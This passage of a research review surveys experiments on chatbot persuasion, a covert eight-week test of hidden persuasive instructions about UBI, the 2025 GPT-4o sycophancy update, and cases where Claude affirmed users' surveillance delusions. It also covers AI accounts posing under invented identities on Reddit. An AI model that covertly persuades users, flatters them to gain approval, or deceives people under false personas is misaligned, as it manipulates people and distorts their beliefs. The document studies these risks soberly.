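| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be due to chance. The last two rows of the table understate how far the gap narrowed, because the researchers calculated them differently. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the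 debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, since averages could hide a few very persuasive people. The best, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, four below the AI's. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

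Most campaigning reaches voters through advertising rather than debaters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with 30- to 60-second campaign videos in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. They measured the share of people who took the persuader's side, so their results can't be compared with shifts on a 100-point scale. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the video raised that share by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by an average of 20.3.

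The result on the minimum wage is weaker evidence. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used a figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. That gave 5.9 percentage points for the video, against 13.6 for the chatbots. Without the adjustment, the video's figure would have been 9.7, still below the chatbots'. A chatbot also gets several minutes of a person's attention, while a video gets one at most. The comparison shows which is more persuasive per encounter, but a campaign would also want to know how many people it could reach with each.

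In their second experiment, in November 2025, the researchers compared four newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. On both issues, the chatbots had more effect when they argued for the liberal side than for the conservative side. That may be due to differences between the listeners, because each chatbot argued against its listener's existing view.

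### Is it the number of facts?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues hypothesized that the AI won because it could put far more factual claims into a conversation than a person could. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The earlier British experiment had already provided some evidence for this, since each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

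To test the idea, the researchers delayed the AI's replies by 92 seconds on average and adjusted its instructions daily to keep its messages close to the debaters' average length. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero and a margin of error of under two points.

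The people it talked to noticed the change mostly in the content. Their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by roughly half that. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were almost unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

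This is good evidence that length and speed together give the AI its advantage. It is weaker evidence that facts are the reason, because a limit on words also removes examples, reassurance and replies to objections. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random. They also cannot say why more claims would help. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a given person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

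Other experiments give the explanation only partial support. Lin and colleagues told some of their chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada this cut the rise in intended votes for Pierre Poilievre from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points, but had no significant effect on intended votes for Carney, or on stated votes in Poland. Chen and colleagues told chatbots to supply facts, the instruction that had worked best in Britain, and found no overall benefit. It seemed to make Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations in which a chatbot cited more sources and figures were no more persuasive. Conversations in which it urged people to act, such as by signing a petition or calling a representative, were much more persuasive, though a chatbot may make such suggestions to people it has already persuaded.

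These findings are easier to reconcile if the instruction does not necessarily increase the number of claims a model makes. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and figures were in each conversation, but did not count claims. GPT-5 may already have been making plenty of claims without the instruction, and the instruction may have made its arguments duller. Counting the claims in those conversations would test this guess. Until then, the number of claims is the best available explanation for why the AI was more persuasive than people, but it is a poor guide to which instructions will make a particular model most persuasive.

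### From opinions to actions

Changing what people say in a survey matters less if they never act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After talking to a chatbot, people could go to a separate website and sign a petition with their name and email address. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

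A persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, donations to the organisation behind the petition also rose by about eight pence per person. Signing a petition is a small commitment, but a larger one than answering a survey question.

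The same study cast doubt on using opinion shifts to predict behaviour. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, there was almost no correlation between changing opinions and gaining signatures (0.05, where 1 is a perfect relationship). The second experiment compared eight styles of persuasion and found a correlation of 0.18, which was not statistically significant. With so few combinations and styles to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. The results for the style based on facts and evidence are more informative, because it was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at gaining signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the techniques gained the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

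A likely reason is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who did. A developer that tested only opinions could therefore miss how well its model mobilises sympathisers. All eight styles worked, and they varied much less in their effect on signatures than on opinions. For someone who wants people to act, getting them into the conversation may matter more than the choice of style.

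The AI Security Institute's contest between AI and human experts ended with a test of behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, an approach that earlier work had found effective at getting people to act. The canvassers do not usually raise money by text, as they did here, and giving a few pence from a bonus is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly direct debit.

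### Why an earlier analysis found a tie

These results seem to conflict with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), published in the same month as the *Science* and *Nature* papers. It pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI directly with human persuaders. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 30, as in the invented tram survey, that is a lead of 0.6 points, and the margin of error allows for at most about three. An older review by Huang and Wang, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, covered 121 experiments and also found little difference between AI and people.

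Part of the explanation is the age of the models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In one of the seven studies they included, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between an earlier Claude model and campaign advertising. When members of Chen's team repeated the comparison in a very similar setting with newer models, the chatbots were more persuasive than the advertising.

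The format of the studies probably matters as much. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message and could not reply. In that format, a human writer has time to think and look things up, and both sides produce about the same amount of text. If the AI's advantage comes from how much it can say in a live conversation, we would expect a tie here, just as the slowed-down AI tied with the debaters. Hölbling and colleagues found that conversation favoured the models when they analysed model, format and topic together. But they warn that 12 results are too few for such an analysis, and the analysis also implied that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

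Researchers disagreed in early 2025 about whether conversation makes a model more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring clearly improved on a generic message from a model. The British experiment described above found much the same about tailoring, but a clear benefit from conversation. The pooled result is therefore a fair summary of how persuasive older models were, mostly in short messages, but it is a poor guide to live conversation with the models of late 2025 and 2026. The seven studies also varied so much that their average describes none of them well.

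### How long the effects last, and who took part

Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off. A month after the British experiment of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. Lin and colleagues found about a third remaining after more than a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues again questioned people from their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects of the AI and the canvassers on donations were no longer detectable after four and a half months. An effect that lasts for weeks can still matter if the conversation takes place shortly before a vote. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect or add to it.

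All these figures come from volunteers, nearly all of them in paid online surveys. The AI Security Institute's team paid about £12 an hour, and its conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. People who sign up for such work may be more patient with a long political argument than the average voter, and they have less reason to walk away. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia reports. This may have made them warier, or more willing to hear the argument out.

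The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so a campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers might do better than the debaters did. They were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and the AI might not do as well against a friend or a family doctor. Almost all of this research used text, so it does not show how a chatbot that speaks aloud would compare with a person talking face to face.

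Every chatbot in these experiments was told to persuade. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, only one conversation is on record in which a chatbot declined to argue its assigned side. But most people use chatbots that have no such instructions, and when Velez and colleagues hid similar instructions in eight weeks of everyday conversations, the effect on political views was small.

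## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use?

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be more discreet. To measure how much influence such a company could have, Velez and colleagues ran their own chatbot service in the summer of 2026 and secretly changed its instructions for some users.

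### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot had web search, voice and file uploads, much like ChatGPT. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, or on Claude Sonnet 5 for people who chose the advanced mode. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to get used to the chatbot by using it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in it rose slightly in that time, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

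On 4 August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to persuade | Neutral, about autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Neutral, about autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Openly persuasive |

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. Both facts should have made persuasion easier.

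The hidden instruction was to argue against each person's existing position on UBI, or in a random direction if the person was neutral. When a conversation touched on a topic such as taxes or poverty, the chatbot was to mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences of argument. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the point fitted naturally. If a second model flagged a mention in the last paragraph of a reply as forced, the system deleted that paragraph.

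The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see universal basic income (UBI) mentioned. After five weeks only a third had, even though participants earned $4 for each week in which they held ten conversations. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest, along with suggested questions about money and the economy. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen UBI mentioned. Without these additions, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks. UBI came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

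Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

The stealth effect narrowly passed the researchers' preregistered statistical test. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from zero to 0.069 SD. The true effect could therefore be zero or twice the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to the effect of the open conversation. In seven weekly surveys during the experiment, the researchers detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

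### Where the laboratory effect went

The average effect on a group equals the share of people exposed multiplied by the effect on those exposed. Here the relevant share is a little lower than 60%, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing the side it had been given. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. The researchers estimated the effect on those people at 0.068 SD, which gives

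0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035 SD,

the same as the measured average apart from rounding. The agreement is not a separate check on the result, since the researchers obtained 0.068 by dividing the average effect by the share exposed. The division also assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

Someone who applied the result of the open conversation to every user would have predicted a shift of 0.36 SD. Correcting for exposure would have lowered the prediction to 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, which is still five times too high. So in this experiment, limited exposure explains a factor of about two, and the weaker effect on the people who were exposed explains a further factor of about five. To forecast a chatbot's effect on public opinion, one needs to know how many people it will reach and what sort of conversation they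 will have.

Stealth conversations probably had a weaker effect partly because they covered UBI more briefly. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, against 212 in the open one. Fading may explain more of the difference, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a stealth conversation could have taken place weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD, or two-fifths of the open conversation's. This is only suggestive, because the researchers looked at that group after the fact and people fell into it based on what they chose to talk about.

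More frequent exposure did not make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give it the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so this is poor evidence about the effect of daily exposure.

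Secrecy does not seem to have been the obstacle. In a pilot during the first month, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, then paid people to discuss social media with it. Their opinions moved by 0.17 SD relative to people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had almost vanished by the end of September. The pilot was less rigorous than the main experiment because the researchers had not preregistered it. Still, it suggests that a hidden instruction can work moderately well when something else ensures that the subject comes up, as it would with a chatbot built for one purpose, such as advising people on their pensions.

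### Could so small an effect decide a vote?

Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot measure, counting support as a yes vote and every other answer as a no. The stealth chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

Suppose 100,000 people vote in the tram referendum, half of them use the same chatbot, and it quietly favours the tram. Without the chatbot, the tram would lose by 50,400 votes to 49,600. If the chatbot switches one user in a hundred from no to yes, 500 people change sides and the tram wins by 50,100 to 49,900. At the upper end of the interval, 1,850 people would change sides. At the lower end, the chatbot would backfire and the tram would lose 800 votes.

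The example overstates the chatbot's likely effect on a real vote. In the experiment, it argued against whatever each person already thought, whereas a company with an agenda would push everyone the same way and could win over only those who did not already agree. People also know more about a real referendum than most Americans know about UBI. But the interval is too wide to rule out the danger. An experiment of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 3.4 points and would often miss a smaller one, and many elections are decided by less than 3.4 points.

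### What users noticed

On five-point scales, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. Their willingness to recommend it to a friend was 0.13 points lower, and their willingness to keep using it was 0.14 points lower. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion can therefore drive customers away.

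The evidence that stealth persuasion drives customers away is weak. The differences were small, the two groups trusted the chatbot about equally, and the stealth group sent about as many messages as everyone else. Participants may have stayed because they were paid, so the experiment could not show whether dissatisfied customers would have gone elsewhere. A company that controlled a popular chatbot might also accept a slightly lower rating in order to persuade its users.

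The evidence that users would object is stronger for a company that pushes harder. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one on how likely it was to be trying to persuade them, compared with 0.13 for the stealth chatbot. The researchers also took 437 messages that had led the stealth chatbot to bring up universal basic income, and generated the reply that an openly persuasive chatbot would have given. A reward model, which is a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of pairs. If users dislike persuasion in proportion to how strong it is, a company cannot easily persuade them strongly and keep them happy. Nobody has tested this on real customers over a long period.

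### How often politics comes up

Most figures on how often users bring up politics with chatbots come from conversations with Claude, because its developer, Anthropic, publishes data on them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis by Free Systems, uses data that Anthropic released for April and May.

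| What the researchers counted | Period in 2026 | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and public records as the main subject (Free Systems) | April–May | About 0.5% |
| Anything touching on politics, policy or social issues (Anthropic) | September | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting (Anthropic) | September | 0.51% |
| Requests for a voting recommendation (Anthropic) | September | 0.01% |
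| The midterm elections, on the experimental service (Velez and colleagues) | August–September | 0.7% |
| Anything touching on politics (Anthropic) | Election Day | About 10% |
| Elections or voting (Anthropic) | Election Day | More than 5% |

The first two rows differ mainly because of what they count. Anthropic's broad category includes people following the news, researching public policy for work and navigating government services. If Anthropic used the same definitions both times, the share of conversations about elections rose about tenfold in the six weeks to Election Day, while the broad political share less than doubled. An estimate from an ordinary week would therefore be far too low for Election Day, when exposure matters most.

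Free Systems found a milder version of the same pattern in the spring. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later. Anthropic had also seen election-related use rise in the week of the 2024 presidential election.

Most of these people want information. Nearly half of the political conversations that Free Systems examined ended in an explanation, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation. The 0.01% in Anthropic's September sample amounts to roughly 25 conversations out of 250,000.

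Even a small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. About one American voter in seven used AI for election information in 2024, according to a survey cited in Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, a website that tracks what chatbots tell voters. Members of the stealth group averaged about 65 conversations over the eight weeks. If 0.51% of all conversations concerned elections and were spread among people by chance, about 28% of people with 65 conversations would discuss an election at least once (1 − 0.9949^65). The real share is probably lower, because such conversations cluster among people who follow politics. Mentions of UBI clustered too. They appeared in 3.4% of conversations and would have reached nearly nine in ten of the stealth group if spread by chance, but they reached six in ten.

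Velez and colleagues expect clustering to limit the danger further, since people who follow politics closely tend to have the firmest opinions. That seems right for a presidential race but less convincing for contests about which even an engaged voter knows nothing. Anthropic found that users asked Claude far more often to help them choose, or to choose for them, in judicial races and on ballot measures. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report about Mia Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who faced dozens of local contests. She photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, and Claude at first declined to answer.

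A voter who asks a chatbot for guidance on an unfamiliar judge or ballot measure has no opinion to defend and may hear no other argument before voting. Few people vote in some of these contests, so a small number of votes can decide them. No published study measures how often voters follow such guidance, although this may be where ordinary chatbot use has its largest political effect.

### Is the danger overstated?

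Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot campaign would spend between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 using traditional methods. Generating the messages costs almost nothing, but the campaign must still pay to reach people, so it saves only between a quarter and a half overall. The difficulty of reaching people also limits the good that persuasive chatbots could do, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories.

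*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), published two weeks after the midterms, makes the most sweeping version of the sceptical case. Tadepalli calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have agreed to pay attention and treat the chatbot as a trusted source. He argues that if AI were as powerful outside the laboratory, there should be signs of it, and he finds none. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign governments' influence operations have used ChatGPT for years, and the ones OpenAI described in its first report on the subject had hardly any audience.

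His best evidence concerns actual conversations. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of those it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. For 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. Even if each long exchange had been as effective as the open conversation about UBI, which shifted votes by 21 percentage points, the campaign would have gained 36 to 71 votes.

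The rest of Tadepalli's evidence is weaker. The failure of an AI-generated advertisement reveals little about persuasion in conversation. An election result also could not reveal the one-point shift that Velez and colleagues estimated, because a polling error of four points would hide it. Tadepalli is right that nobody has seen chatbots transform an election, but his evidence cannot show whether they moved one slightly.

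In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. He puts AI's overall ability to persuade between an ordinary person's and a typical professional persuader's. But he suspects that experiments underestimate what the models can do, because ethics rules keep researchers from letting them lie and exploit people.

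His main example is a covert study in which researchers in Zurich had AI accounts debate on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI also used for its tests. The accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. Linch reports that the Zurich team used GPT-4o, whose arguments contractors had rated at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test. The two figures measure different things, because the contractors judged the quality of arguments and the forum users reported whether they had changed their minds. The study also avoided the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli emphasise, getting people's attention, because the forum's users invite argument. So it is good evidence that deception can work outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could get the attention of people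 who haven't invited an argument.

Velez and colleagues, whose results are the sceptics' strongest support, are careful not to overgeneralise from the one issue they tested. They chose it because opinions on it should be easy to move, so they would expect less persuasion on abortion or in a high-profile race. A company, however, could tilt its chatbot's answers slightly to the left or right across hundreds of subjects. That would create many more opportunities to persuade people, though it would also give outsiders more chances to notice.

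The researchers changed only the hidden instruction, and that instruction was restrained. They did not retrain the models to persuade, although post-training was among the most effective methods in the British laboratory experiment. They also did not have the chatbot draw on slanted sources when it discussed UBI. A chatbot that did so could mislead people while appearing to report what it had found. Either method might make a passing mention more persuasive without making it longer. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

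The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first to see whether the effect lasted, but cancelled it because they had found so little effect. They asked about opinions, so they could not tell whether the chatbot made anyone more likely to vote or donate. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may keep using the same chatbot. The findings reflect how people used chatbots in 2026, and chatbots would have far more opportunities to persuade people if the population consulted them about most decisions.

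Sceptics doubt that a company could swing public opinion by discreetly changing its chatbot's instructions, and at present they have the stronger argument. The only direct test found an effect close to zero, even though conditions mostly favoured persuasion. The sceptics' case is much weaker when people ask a chatbot for advice on a decision, because those users have chosen the subject and are already attentive.

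Two experiments from November 2026 tested advice of that kind and got conflicting results. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and it gave more facts and stated its opinion more often. Yet donations did not differ between the groups. How convincing people find a chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

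Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, found that advice did affect behaviour. They surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. A survey of opinions about inflation would have missed most of this. People may be more willing to act on advice about their own budget than on a request to give money away, which would help explain why Cheung found no effect.

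## How do chatbots sway people when nobody has told them to?

On 24 April 2025, nine days after dropping persuasion from its safety framework, OpenAI began rolling out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had not intended this, and its written rules discouraged it.

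### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and recent data, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It gave no results showing how much each change contributed to the sycophancy, so the new reward is a likely but unproven cause.

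| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious users | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None |

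The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn approval, and the trial relied heavily on measures of approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in it. Only the expert testers expressed unease. OpenAI launched the model anyway because the other results were good, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode. OpenAI did not say how many of them received the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, so the new version probably reached most people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT that weekend. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

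OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy, but the company had no test to catch a breach before a model reached the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to offer some versions to volunteers first. Its most far-reaching promise was to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, which could have stopped this update. That promise will also be the hardest for outsiders to check, because it depends on how seriously managers take a tester's unease.

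### Why training on approval produces flattery

In reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, the model writes replies to a prompt and the developer's reward signals score them. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each reply's score is a weighted mix of several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it.

Suppose a resident misreads a figure and writes a letter to the council claiming that the tram will bankrupt the city. She shows the letter to the chatbot. One possible reply points out the mistake, and another praises the letter. The scores here are invented.

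| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if it counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the figure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Praises the letter | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The correction scores 0.3 higher than praise on the main signal and 0.4 lower on approval, so praise gets the higher total score once approval makes up more than 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%, of the weight. A developer who gives approval more weight, for the sensible reason that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, can pass that threshold without noticing or ever deciding that the chatbot should flatter people.

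Anthropic has found a similar pattern in its own data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, a risk they call disempowerment potential. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. The researchers also found that a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply, although it was meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones.

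OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Anthropic's summary of the study suggests that this would solve only part of the problem. Ratings fell below average when people had apparently acted on Claude's moral judgments or sent messages it had drafted, but stayed high when people had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it. Unlike someone who regrets sending a message, someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain.

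### How a long conversation strengthens a false belief

A language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues may be spying on him, because two of them fell silent when he walked in. The chatbot replies that his suspicion makes sense. He takes this as a second opinion, grows more confident, and mentions a fault on his computer. The spying is now an established premise of the conversation, so the chatbot interprets the fault as further evidence. He starts looking for more signs and reports those too. A friend might have interrupted this cycle, either by knowing the colleagues or by getting bored and changing the subject.

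Sharma and colleagues found real conversations of this kind, many of which ran to 30 or 50 exchanges or more. Claude told users "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN" when they presented technical glitches and social media activity as proof of coordinated surveillance. In other conversations it agreed that users were prophets or gods. The most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement, followed by precise claims about things nobody could know. Inventing facts was less common. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, usually with the user asking for more.

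OpenAI has said that its safeguards can fall short in long conversations. It later reported more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations, but that figure comes from its results on suicide and self-harm, so it is little evidence of how well the safeguards handle delusions.

### How common are reliance and delusion?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of trouble. Platformer converted these estimates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

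| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had clinicians review the guides, and used them to find matching conversations. It warned that rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test will find 99 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flag about 10,000 who do not. OpenAI gave no margin of error for its rates, so the true figures could be much lower. They could also be higher, since some people in trouble show no sign of it in what they type.

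The company also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by about 80%. In difficult conversations of this kind, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians often differed on what a good reply is, agreeing with one another only 71–77% of the time across all the mental health topics. Six months after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

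Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead of users. They took 1.5 million from one week in December 2025, removed irrelevant ones, such as most coding help, and had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the rest. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and one in 6,000 to distort actions. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions. About one conversation in 2,000 showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief.

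These grades are rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader that regularly confused "moderate" with "severe" could still reach that figure. The researchers also found that the problem became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether Claude, its users, or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed.

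None of these rates shows that chatbots cause delusions. Some ChatGPT users would develop psychosis without chatbots, so OpenAI would find a rate above zero even if its product were harmless. Sharma and colleagues found more distortion in conversations with vulnerable users. This may be because vulnerable people are easier to mislead, because distressed people bring up more of the claims that a sycophantic model endorses, or both.

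OpenAI was facing lawsuits when it published its figures, as Windows Report's *OpenAI Reveals Data on ChatGPT Users Showing Signs of Mental Health Crises* noted. A lawsuit can reveal the full record of what a chatbot told one person, which no statistic provides. But a complaint contains allegations, and even a proven case would not show how often such harm occurs.

Experiments are better evidence of cause, though they deal with milder effects. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice made people less inclined to behave considerately in personal conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure to such advice affected how satisfied people were with human company. An equivalent experiment on delusions would be unethical, so evidence about them will have to come from case histories and comparisons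 between similar people who do and do not use chatbots.

### Does it matter if the chatbot remembers you?

Akbulut, Breuch and their co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, tested whether a chatbot influences people more when it has information about their history. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions. One had no information about the user, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

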